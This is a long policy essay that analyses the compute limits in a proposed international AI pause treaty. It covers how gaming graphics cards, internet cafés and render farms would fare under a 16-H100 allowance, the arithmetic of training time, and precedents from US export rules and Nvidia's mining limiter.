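People have already argued over how much faster AI chips are than home computers. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said that AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than standard computers. The comparison was with consumer CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a computer's ordinary programs. The supplement used this comparison to argue that monitoring AI chips would have little effect on anybody else.

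In an online discussion, a critic argued that the supplement should have compared an H100 with graphics cards rather than CPUs, because a home user's graphics card would reach a limit on AI hardware before the CPU did. The critic also doubted that an H100 was thousands of times better than a graphics card.

A co-author of the passage largely agreed. He thought the gap between an H100 and the top consumer cards was certainly not a thousandfold and probably not even tenfold. The passage mentioned CPUs because its source did, but later editing had obscured this, so the supplement now has a clearer footnote. He still defended comparing AI chips with average computers as well, because he cared most about how much the treaty would burden the public. He thought banning the best gaming cards would be tolerable, but banning consumer laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible. He guessed that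 an H100 is 3 to 300 times better than most consumer laptops at AI tasks, but knew of no good study to cite for this.

Nvidia's figures support his claim of "within a factor of ten" for new high-end cards, but not for the card that a typical gamer owns. An H100 is 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090 by the higher count and 4.7 times as fast with 32-bit totals. It is 8 times as fast as an RTX 5070 by the higher count and 16 times as fast with 32-bit totals. The older RTX 3070, which belongs to the same generation as Steam's most popular card, has a twelfth of an H100's speed even by the higher count.

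Someone else in the discussion argued that an H100 and an RTX 5080 are about equally fast, at some 50 TFLOP/s, and differ mainly in memory, then partly withdrew the claim. The number is roughly correct for the general-purpose circuits on each chip. But AI work runs mostly on separate matrix circuits, where the H100 is 4.4 times as fast, or nearly nine times as fast when results are added up in 32-bit precision. A treaty annex would need to specify which circuits to count. Otherwise, a manufacturer could honestly report either figure.

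The defense based on average computers has a weakness too, because it compares an H100 with a laptop's CPU. Most of a modern laptop's computing power is in its graphics circuits, as another comment pointed out, so that comparison does not show how a rule would affect laptops. As the table shows, a powerful gaming laptop has less than a quarter of an H100's speed, and the MIRI draft would allow 53 such laptops in one place.

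The co-author also expected the treaty to control the desktop graphics cards that Nvidia markets for AI. He estimated that they are within a factor of three of data-center chips on most measures. These cards look much like gaming cards and fit in the same kind of computer, so people who own them for purposes other than AI are among those most likely to approach the limit.

### Innocent owners near the line

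The treaty's drafters would have to choose whether gaming hardware counts as AI chips. If it does, the MIRI draft adds together all the chips in one place, regardless of who owns them or what they are used for. According to Scher and colleagues, chips count if someone *could* configure them for training or running AI, so those used for game servers, video editing or scientific simulation would not be exempt.

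A household with one RTX 5090, two RTX 5070s, a top gaming laptop and a PlayStation 5 Pro would have 1.05 H100-equivalents of speed and 96 gigabytes of memory, less than 8% of each limit. It could own 13 times as much gaming hardware without needing an inspector, or six times as much if the limit were eight H100s.

The family might still come to official attention if they bought three RTX 5090s at once, because the cards total 1.27 H100-equivalents and governments would monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The purchase could appear in a sales record, but it would be legal.

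**A four-card workstation.** Film editors and engineers sometimes put several graphics cards in one machine. Four RTX 5090s have 1.7 H100-equivalents and 128 gigabytes of memory, about a tenth of each limit. Nvidia's professional card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, uses the same chip with more of its cores switched on and has 96 gigabytes of memory, as Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* describes. If speed rises in line with the number of cores, each of these cards is worth about 0.47 H100s. Four would have 1.9 H100-equivalents and 384 gigabytes, which is 30% of the memory limit. An office with four such workstations would exceed the memory limit, with 1,536 gigabytes, while using less than half the permitted speed.

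The draft's limits are most awkward for internet cafés and esports halls. A hall with 100 PCs, each with an RTX 5070, has 12.5 H100-equivalents of speed and 1,200 gigabytes of memory, just inside both limits. A 107th PC would exceed the memory limit. Under the November 2025 version, the same business could have had 128 PCs. A hall with RTX 5090s would exceed the draft's allowance with its 38th PC.

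The test for fast links is based on the combined speed of all connections between machines, so 26 PCs on an ordinary one-gigabit local network could exceed 25 gigabits per second, depending on how inspectors do the sum. The hall would meet the location test either way, so the link test does not help the owner.

The owner of an internet café would also find the remedy hard to use. A business with too many chips is supposed to move them into a monitored data center and use them remotely, but the café's customers come for the fast PC in front of them. The café would therefore have to accept monitoring on its premises or replace its hardware. On a literal reading, the rule could also cover a gaming party where a few hundred guests bring their own computers to a hall for a weekend, because the definition of a covered cluster has no minimum duration.

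Animation studios draw the frames of a film on groups of computers called render farms. A farm of ten computers with four RTX 5090s each has 40 cards, or 16.9 H100-equivalents, which is just over the speed limit. The cards have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, just within the memory limit. If inspectors used the cards' speed with 32-bit running totals, the farm would have only 8.5 H100-equivalents and would be legal without monitoring. This is one of the few cases in which the dispute about running totals decides the outcome. With one more card, the farm would exceed the memory limit and need monitoring whichever speed was used.

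Moving to a monitored facility would burden the studio less than the café, because rendering can run remotely and a data center could host the cards. The studio would still have to let inspectors confirm that it was making films, and some clients might object to outsiders seeing unreleased work.

In a Mac, the processor and the graphics circuits share one pool of memory. The MIRI draft limits "accelerator memory" but does not say whether a shared pool counts, which matters for a few large-memory Macs. Shared memory may also complicate hardware surveys. Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026) reported that graphics hardware with 16 gigabytes of memory had overtaken hardware with 8 gigabytes on Steam, at 25.9% of users against 25.32%. HotHardware suspected that shared memory had inflated the result, because most of the popular graphics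 cards have less than 16 gigabytes.

If the shared memory pool counts in full, 11 Macs or 11 DGX Sparks with 128 gigabytes each would exceed the memory limit. Apple has also sold a desktop Mac with 512 gigabytes, and a small software company could exceed the limit with three of those. Even if each were ten times as fast as the estimate for the M5 Max, their combined speed would be about 1.1 H100-equivalents, a fifteenth of what the draft allows.

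Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent illegal training spread over many sites, and three slow Macs would contribute very little to that. The drafters could exempt such machines by ignoring memory in clusters below some minimum speed. But the exemption would also cover machines that train slowly yet have enough memory to run big open-weight models well. As long as existing models are safe to run, there is good reason to leave the owners of these machines alone. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, the memory limit would be more useful than the limit on computing power, and the exemption would have to be removed.

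## Deriving the allowance from a limit on training

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to train a model that their draft forbids. The calculation uses four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real training run achieves. Chips fall short of the rated speed mainly because they wait for data from their own memory or from other chips. Dividing the size of a run by the first three quantities gives the time it takes.

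### From 16 chips to two years

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call "realistic but optimistic". The calculation then runs as follows:

1. An H100 performs about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed.
2. At 50% utilization, it really performs 989 trillion.
3. Sixteen of them perform 15,824 trillion, or about 1.58 × 10^16.
4. At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, which is 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years.

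The choice of 8-bit arithmetic matters because the draft counts an 8-bit operation in full toward the limits on training, although a 16-bit operation does more work. A developer using 16-bit arithmetic would take twice as long to reach each limit, so 16 chips would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The table applies the same assumptions to other allowances. Its middle column covers the draft's separate limit on further training of existing models.

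| H100s | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training) | 10^24 FLOP (ban on new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 | 44 hours | 18 days | 6 months |

Utilization is the least certain of these inputs. At 30% instead of 50%, 16 H100s would take 3.3 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Gaming cards would probably have lower utilization because the connections between them are slow. The 37 RTX 5090s that the draft allows match 16 H100s in rated speed, but at 20% utilization they would need about five years. A single RTX 5090 at 50% would take nine months to reach 10^22 FLOP and 76 years to reach 10^24.

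### How well the hardware limit supports the training limits

The limit of 16 chips works fairly well for new models. At that limit, a training run would take 730 days, which MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected. AI chips also typically stay in use for only a few years, so the hardware might not outlast a much longer run. With eight chips the run would take four years, and with 64 it would take six months, which a determined group could easily manage.

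Two years is still short compared with a pause that might last for decades. A limit on speed slows a patient developer but doesn't cap their total computation, and someone who ran 16 H100s for 20 years could perform 10^25 FLOP. The calculation also assumes that each holding works alone, so the draft treats machines that share a job as one cluster.

The allowance does almost nothing to enforce the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Anyone with 16 H100s could pass it in about a week without telling the authorities, and halving the allowance would only make that two weeks. To make such a run take two years, the draft would have to limit people to 0.16 H100s, roughly the speed of one PlayStation 5 Pro. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. They want approval for larger runs mainly so that officials can check for forbidden new methods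 and track what a given amount of training can achieve, but officials could do neither for runs that developers hide.

The limit on further training is a bigger problem. Further training above 10^23 FLOP is banned outright, but 16 H100s could reach that limit in 73 days, and eight could reach it in less than five months. To make it take two years, the allowance would have to be 1.6 H100s, or fewer than four RTX 5090s. So the hardware limit makes illegal training infeasibly slow for new models, but not for further training of old ones. There, the drafters have to rely on the law, whistleblowers and the difficulty of the work. The newer limit on memory helps a little, since training a large model requires memory for much more than its parameters.

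An appendix to the draft uses the same arithmetic to decide which clusters governments should find first. Governments would have one day to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. These deadlines roughly match how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10^24 FLOP: 1.2 days for 10,000 chips, 12 days for 1,000, 117 days for 100, and 731 days for 16. A cluster of 100,000 could reach that total in under three hours, so inspectors would have to watch it from the start. For the small clusters, two years is probably more realistic than the 120 days in the treaty text.

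### Other reasons for choosing 16

Scher and colleagues also chose 16 because that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own them. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, since clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already difficult to find. They rate satellite images and electricity monitoring as no use against 16 chips. Inspections, sales records, interviews and whistleblowers help somewhat, but domestic authorities could not count on them. They rate four other methods as very useful. Compulsory reporting and payments for handing over chips depend on owners coming forward, while sting operations and monitoring of the black market are better at catching people who are still buying chips than those who already have them.

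MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The limit is therefore a compromise. A higher limit could let more people train dangerous models legally and without monitoring, while a lower one would lead to more undetected violations. The drafters can't calculate the best limit because they don't know how much training is dangerous or how many small clusters inspectors would miss.

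This is why they say that negotiators should treat their numbers "only as guesses". They expect the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, even though that would be harder to enforce, and would leave the decision to the treaty's technical body. The most likely reason for a reduction is better training methods, which would let 16 chips produce a more capable model in the same two years. Moving to eight chips would offset only a twofold improvement in those methods.

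### Why the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP

The two-year figure matters only if 10^24 FLOP is a sensible limit on training. MIRI says nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself.

Scaling laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as its developers use more computation, but they don't show when a particular ability will appear. They are also based on methods and data staying the same, and both have been improving quickly. An effective ban on research might eventually make better predictions possible, but the drafters have to choose a number before then.

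MIRI set the limit below the training computation of the best models because it thought those models might already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. MIRI also expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, during which better methods would make 10^24 FLOP of training more dangerous. A limit at the level of the best 2025 models would have left no margin for those improvements.

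The nearest well-known models were slightly above the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI estimates that a run at the ceiling would cost around $1 million. Scher and colleagues base their cost estimates on October 2025 rental prices for newer Nvidia chips. Existing laws set much higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those above 10^26.

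MIRI describes its ceiling as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It also gambles that methods developed illegally afterward won't make 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold, enough. Monitoring only large, declared runs is safe only if both gambles succeed. The aim is to prevent superintelligence, and some improvement on existing models would be tolerable if anyone could be sure where to stop. Someone who wanted a pause mainly to protect jobs might prefer a lower ceiling, because even small improvements could put people out of work.

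### What models near the ceiling can do now

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is higher for more capable models. The table compares models trained with a few times 10^24 FLOP to some trained with far more.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
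| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

Epoch AI calls its computation estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the uncertainty in the scores is larger than the gaps among the top four models. Even so, Kimi K2.5 was about as capable as Grok 4 and used roughly a ninetieth of the computation. Kimi K2.5 has since fallen behind the best models. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a ten-point gap represents eight or nine months of progress.

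All the models in the table exceed the ceiling, so they may overstate what a lawful run could produce. Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is probably below it. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at each step. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of one). Each trillion tokens would then take about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the model would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is rough because long documents and learning by trial and error add to the total.

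According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-Next can edit code over many steps, use software tools and recover from failed attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, it equals or beats several models with ten times as many active parameters. However, a much larger Qwen model generated part of its training data, so its results don't show what a small training run can achieve on its own.

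For a model with as few active parameters as this one, the limit on further training looks rather generous, because it would allow a considerable modification. The Qwen team turned an existing general model into a programming specialist partly by training it on "trillions of tokens" of additional material. By the same rule of thumb, 10^23 FLOP would be enough for more than five trillion.

Newer open-weight models have more worrying abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, examined security fixes for the Firefox browser that users had not yet received and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An earlier model in the series, GLM-4.7, took about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GLM-5.3 may have taken much more, so its abilities are only a loose guide to what is possible near the ceiling.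 They are also far from superintelligence, but they weaken the case for treating models of this general class as harmless.

### The case for 64 chips

In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic argued that a limit of 16 H100s was too strict. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s would take 1,981 years to match them at 50% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. The critic suggested an allowance small enough that a private cluster would still need about 50 years to match those runs if methods became ten times as efficient. That works out at 64 H100s, which would take 495 years with present methods.

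One of the draft's authors replied that the main disagreement was about the target. The critic measured the allowance against the largest existing models, while the draft uses a ceiling 500 times lower. The author also recommended calculating with 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the critic's times. Sixteen chips would then need about 990 years to match the largest runs, and 64 chips with better methods would need 25 years.

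The critic's arithmetic is correct, and 64 chips is a cautious answer given the premises. If training runs became dangerous at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in the largest runs, MIRI's two-year standard would justify an allowance of about 800 H100s. But anyone who accepts those premises should first object to the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because the allowance follows from it. With that ceiling in place, 64 chips are too many, because they could reach it in six months.

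The premise that the largest runs are safe rests on a short record. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3, came out in February 2025, and that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Less than two years without a catastrophe is some evidence of safety. It is weaker evidence about a model that somebody trains in secret and runs without restrictions, because most of the models above 10^26 FLOP run on their makers' servers, where the companies can restrict or withdraw them.

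The critic's tenfold margin for better methods is also small. Another participant observed that AI methods have improved more than tenfold over the past 50 years. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, improvements would use up the margin in just over two years, unless the ban on research slowed them.

Another commenter raised the possibility that 10^20 FLOP is enough for superintelligence. One H100 can perform that many operations in little more than a day, so an allowance of either 16 or 64 chips would offer no protection. The commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit so low. This is a good reason not to keep cutting the allowance for every conceivable danger, but it doesn't help choose between 16 and 64 chips.

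That choice matters only if models become dangerous within a fairly narrow range of training compute. In two years, 16 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP and 64 could perform 4 × 10^24. Anyone can already download models from the top of that range, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which has not caused a catastrophe. With present methods, a model trained for two years on 64 chips would probably be no more dangerous than what is already available, so the critic's number looks acceptable. The case for 16 depends on methods getting better. If they improve threefold each year, the stricter limit would delay the point at which a private cluster could produce the same model by about 15 months.

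## Choosing a rule for consumer chips

An allowance of any size affects gamers only if the agreement counts their graphics cards as AI chips, and nobody has settled whether it should. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialized AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards and processors to later research, including whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. Its fairly hopeful view of tracking new chips depends on leaving them out. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could monitor those firms, but gaming cards use a different kind of memory.

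The drafters of a pause agreement could count gaming chips like any others, exempt them but forbid stockpiling, or leave them unregulated until the world has many more of them. Each approach has published supporters, and American chip policy gives some evidence of how each would work.

### Counting every chip by its performance

The MIRI draft comes closest to the first approach, since its limits depend on speed and memory, not labels. The best argument for this approach comes from Scher and colleagues' explanation of why it isn't enough to track newly made chips. They argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. Likewise, a secret project with 5,000 gaming cards would be equally dangerous whether the world's data centers held one million AI chips or a hundred million.

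Counting by performance is also fairer to hobbyists. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, described building a home computer in 2016 from old server parts, which were much cheaper than equally powerful new hardware. If the agreement exempted only chips sold for gaming, such a hobbyist could need permission for an old data-center chip while a neighbor with a faster gaming card would not.

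The main drawback is that the "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent would extend to ordinary shops. Monitoring H100 sales means watching a small number of specialist dealers, while monitoring gaming cards could mean watching every electronics retailer. It takes nine RTX 5070s to exceed one H100-equivalent, so an internet café replacing ten PCs with new ones that use that card would appear in the same records as buyers of data-center chips.

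The drafters expect few loose chips to remain outside the catalogued clusters, which is reasonable for H100s but wrong for gaming cards, since nearly all of them are loose. The treaty commentary on the If Anyone Builds It website also suggests that authorities interview technicians who know how to build data centers, but this would help little with gaming cards, which people can install without that expertise.

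Drafters could avoid much of this by counting gaming cards toward the cluster limit without monitoring their sales. Cafés and animation studios would still need to know the rule, and inspectors would depend on owners' reports and tips. Some stockpiles would go unnoticed, but authorities could legally act on any they found.

### Exempting gaming cards but preventing stockpiles

Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider the second approach in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These guarantees would come from a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses. Governments would have to decide which chips needed one. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer cards, as long as they made reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any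 one buyer from hoarding them.

They expect governments and big companies to comply, because intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors would probably notice large-scale use of gaming cards. Anyone buying a significant fraction of the world's supply would stand out. If necessary, officials could ask distributors to document that a random sample of their cards had gone to ordinary customers, which would be much less intrusive than a register of owners.

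Aarne and Petrie concede that criminals could still get small amounts of computing power, enough to run or adjust models. They doubt that controls on new cards would help, because recalling the cards already sold would probably be impractical. Someone refused a new card could use an old one. The RTX 3060, still the most common card on Steam, came out in 2021, so a restriction on new cards could take many years to reach most of the cards in use.

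This is a persuasive argument against searching homes for single graphics cards. It is weaker support for exempting gaming cards during a pause, because Aarne and Petrie have a different goal. They think it will probably be enough for an agreement to govern the most advanced models, even as those models keep improving. Whoever has the most computing power would also have the best AI, and could use it to defend against threats from weaker systems. A pause would stop the best models from improving, so defenders could not count on staying ahead. Aarne and Petrie also assume that secure chips would keep criminals from getting powerful models, but such chips would do nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

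The difference in goals matters when judging how many cards are too many. Aarne and Petrie say there probably aren't enough consumer cards for a stockpiling effort to succeed. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written before the release of GPT-5, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, simulated Chinese efforts to collect gaming cards through 2035. It found that a well-funded buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands of them, or even millions. Better policy and enforcement would cut the number to roughly a third.

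IAPS concluded that such a stockpile could not keep up with the most advanced AI, but could quickly reproduce GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took 21 times as much computation as the MIRI draft allows. So someone could easily break a pause with gaming cards, even if Aarne and Petrie are right that the cards can't threaten the leaders of an AI race. A thousand RTX 5090s at 20% utilization could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks.

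An exemption therefore needs a firm rule against stockpiling that sets a maximum number of chips, which Aarne and Petrie do not give. If the maximum were 37 RTX 5090s, the exemption would be effectively the same as the MIRI limit.

The limit could arguably be somewhat higher, because gaming cards work less well together than their rated speeds suggest. IAPS estimated that data-center chips would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025, which would make 16 H100s roughly equivalent to 48 gaming cards. At only 20% utilization, performing 10^24 FLOP in two years would take about 95 RTX 5090s or 320 RTX 5070s. A limit in that range would spare the 40-card render farm and most internet cafés, and still meet MIRI's two-year standard. But it would depend on utilization staying low, and better software could raise utilization.

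Governments could also make gaming cards harder to combine. Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human describes hardware that lets a chip connect only to other chips on an approved list, which caps the size of a cluster. He has advanced AI chips in mind, but a similar limit on gaming cards would affect gamers little, because games rarely need more than one card. It would affect film editors and engineers who use several cards in one machine more.

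Aarne and Petrie suggest a gentler method, a small tax on chips that can run any software or that have very fast connections. The tax would give manufacturers a reason to make more products like game consoles, which already make it difficult to run arbitrary programs. Buyers who only play games might not notice the change, but students, programmers and small studios would pay more because they need PCs that can run any software.

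### Waiting, then limiting production or changing the chips

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would leave consumer hardware alone for now. Alexander explains why in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Linking many weak chips wastes much of their computing power, and by the plan's estimate, training a single frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The Chinese government could perhaps commandeer that many machines, but not secretly.

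The risk would grow if AI made the economy expand very quickly and factories made far more consumer hardware. At present growth rates, Alexander does not expect production to reach about twice its current level before the mid-2030s. If production were heading toward that level, Plan A would have governments adopt one or both of two remedies.

One option is cap-and-trade. A government would cap the total computing power of new consumer devices each year and issue permits for that amount, which manufacturers could buy and sell. Customers would not need a license to buy a device, but they would pay for the permits through higher prices. If permits cost $1,000 per H100-equivalent, for example, they would add about $420 to the price of an RTX 5090 and $150 to the price of a PlayStation 5 Pro.

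The other remedy is to redesign consumer chips so they cannot train AI. Under the combined version, the cap would apply only to chips that could still train models, and companies could make any number of redesigned chips. Alexander imagines a fairly brief tax to hold demand at about its 2034 level while companies prepare the new designs.

The advantage of waiting is that governments might be able to skip the restrictions if AI doesn't cause an economic explosion, Alexander says. That would spare gamers an unnecessary burden. The rules would also apply to a handful of manufacturers instead of millions of customers, and officials wouldn't need to know who owned which chips.

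However, a production cap limits the world's total but not what one person can hold. A rich buyer could outbid gamers for thousands of cards while the total stayed within the cap. Cap-and-trade therefore can't replace a rule against stockpiling, although it would make such a rule easier to enforce by slowing the growth of the total.

Plan A can also wait longer because it would allow much larger training runs than the MIRI draft. The largest runs so far have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the planners mean frontier models of that size, and the number of devices needed is proportional to the computation, a run at the MIRI ceiling would need only 0.01% to 0.02% of the world's phones and computers. Slow connections would still make such a project extremely awkward, but it would be much easier to hide.

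As further reassurance, Alexander notes that the largest successful "decentralized" training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale and used dedicated AI chips in different places. Under the same assumption about the frontier, that is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half of MIRI's ceiling for a new model and five times its limit on further training. This evidence supports waiting under Plan A, but it should worry anyone enforcing the MIRI draft.

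Governments would need to start the redesign early. The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It website cites estimates of two to five years to develop controls on AI chips that could withstand covert tampering by a government, and reports no known significant progress since those estimates appeared. Aarne and Petrie say that secure enclosures could not, at first, be considered tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access, so inspectors would check a random selection of chips for damage. These checks would be harder to carry out on gaming cards, which are kept in people's homes, than on chips in a data center. If governments waited for production to approach the danger level before commissioning new designs, factories would keep making unrestricted chips for several more years, and those could not practically be recalled either.

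Some owners object to the whole idea. The Astral Codex Ten reader was less afraid of losing a laptop than of "DRM on my hardware", meaning locks that let a manufacturer decide what buyers may do with their machines. Someone who never trains an AI model could reasonably share that objection, because a lock that recognizes forbidden programs has to examine permitted ones too, and its mistakes would affect people doing other work.

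### Gaming cards under American export rules

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has had to decide when a gaming card counts as an AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) uses both performance and labels to make that decision. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the changes were meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted data-center chip with several smaller ones, while leaving out certain high-end gaming chips.

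The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, according to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so this second test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine, but it does not apply to gaming chips.

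The RTX 5080 has a TPP of 3,602 and an area of about 378 square millimeters, so its performance density is 9.5. It would fall into the strictest category if Nvidia sold it for data centers, but it is outside that category because it is sold for gaming.

Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more are controlled, but the 2023 rule created an exception for them, which Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes as being for consumer-grade chips. Exporters notify the government before they ship. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) reports that they must supply the chip's performance figures and a data sheet or other documents showing its intended purpose and how the company markets it. Officials then decide whether the chip qualifies. Data-center chips in the strictest category are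 not eligible, as Oracle's *New BIS License Types C67 (NAC) (Notification Required)* explains.

Nvidia's top gaming card in 2023, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285, roughly 10% over the limit. Nvidia then released the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700. It did much the same in the next generation with the RTX 5090 D, which has a TPP of 4,750, compared with 6,704 for the ordinary RTX 5090.

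As these cards show, when a rule applies to each chip separately, the manufacturer can remove a little performance and sell the product freely in any quantity. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because it adds up all the chips in a cluster. Measured by speed, its limit would allow 47 RTX 4090s or 53 of the slower Chinese version, so the cut would let an owner have six more cards. A treaty that exempted every card below a certain TPP would have the same weakness that American officials have been dealing with since 2023.

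Export officials have nonetheless separated gaming products from data-center ones without registering gamers. Aarne and Petrie judge that the 2023 thresholds covered the relevant AI chips, since widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. IAPS would eventually like a technical definition, but it recommends continuing to distinguish products by their design and marketing for now, because chip designers could exploit every purely technical definition proposed so far.

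The 2023 export rule is a limited precedent. Export rules apply to companies that sell across borders, while an allowance would apply to owners at home, and the 2023 rule doesn't limit how many RTX 4090s an American can own. It is useful evidence that officials can define a gaming card, but it hardly bears on whether they could find someone who had collected a thousand of them.

### Restrictions in licenses and in the cards themselves

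Nvidia already tries to keep its gaming cards out of data centers. The license for the GeForce driver, the software a computer needs to use the card, prohibits data-center use. A data center that violates the license risks losing warranty cover and technical support. Aarne and Petrie say that major companies do not take advantage of cheap gaming cards, for both legal and practical reasons.

The license is probably part of the reason for that, but companies that respect a private contract would probably respect a treaty too. IAPS found evidence that Chinese organizations use American gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI jobs, and cites reports of workshops rebuilding cards to suit data centers. It recommends that manufacturers withdraw warranties and support from cards used this way in countries of concern. This would make a large stockpile harder to run, but it would hardly deter a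 government that had decided to break a pause.

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to cooperate, because data-center chips cost far more than gaming cards and they want gaming cards to be a poor substitute. IAPS says Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards. The RTX 5090, which runs at half speed when it keeps 32-bit running totals, may be an example. But IAPS warns that the incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only product Nvidia could sell to Chinese AI companies. A treaty that restricted data-center chips and exempted gaming cards might create that situation.

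The closest precedent for Plan A's redesigned chips is a restriction that Nvidia introduced in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners, who earn money by running calculations on computers, were buying up graphics cards during a shortage. Nvidia designed the RTX 3060 to detect the mining of Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards, and to run it at roughly half speed while games ran normally. Nvidia soon extended the restriction to other cards. The restriction began to weaken within weeks of the first launch, and by the middle of 2022 it no longer slowed determined miners.

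A restriction on AI training would be harder to design than one on Ethereum mining. Mining was one repetitive calculation with a recognizable pattern, while training consists largely of matrix multiplication, which modern games also use. Nvidia's cards run small AI models during play to sharpen the picture and generate extra frames. The redesigned chip would have to allow that work and block training, even though both use many of the same operations.

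The failure of a restriction on training would also matter more than the failure of the mining restriction, which left some gamers waiting longer or paying more for a card. If a training restriction failed after ten years of unlimited production, people would own hundreds of millions of chips that governments had approved on the assumption that nobody could train with them. Leaving out the hardware that large training runs need, such as fast connections and large memories, would be safer than relying on a chip to detect training. Even then, the reports of rebuilt cards suggest that some physical limits can be undone.

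### Matching the rule to the allowance

With a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, counting every chip by performance is the best of these rules. Almost all gamers are far below the limit, and nobody has to decide whether an unusual product is a gaming card. The agreement could allow more gaming cards than their rated speed implies, perhaps 50 to 90 RTX 5090s, and exempt ordinary retail sales from monitoring. A limit of 64 H100-equivalents would allow 151 RTX 5090s and would seldom affect even a large internet café.

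The rule becomes hard to defend as the allowance shrinks. An allowance of eight H100-equivalents would put a café with 100 RTX 5070s over the limit, and an allowance of one would do the same to the household described earlier. An exemption would then be the only way to leave such people alone, but it would let them keep more computing power than the drafters considered safe for anybody else. The drafters could justify that if they believed gaming cards in separate homes were much less dangerous than the same computing power in one place. Otherwise, they would need to have started changing the hardware years earlier.

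| Rule | Allowance it suits | Owners who bear the burden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every chip by performance | About 16 to 64 H100-equivalents | Large internet cafés, render farms, offices with many workstations | Reaches ordinary homes if the allowance falls to about one H100 |
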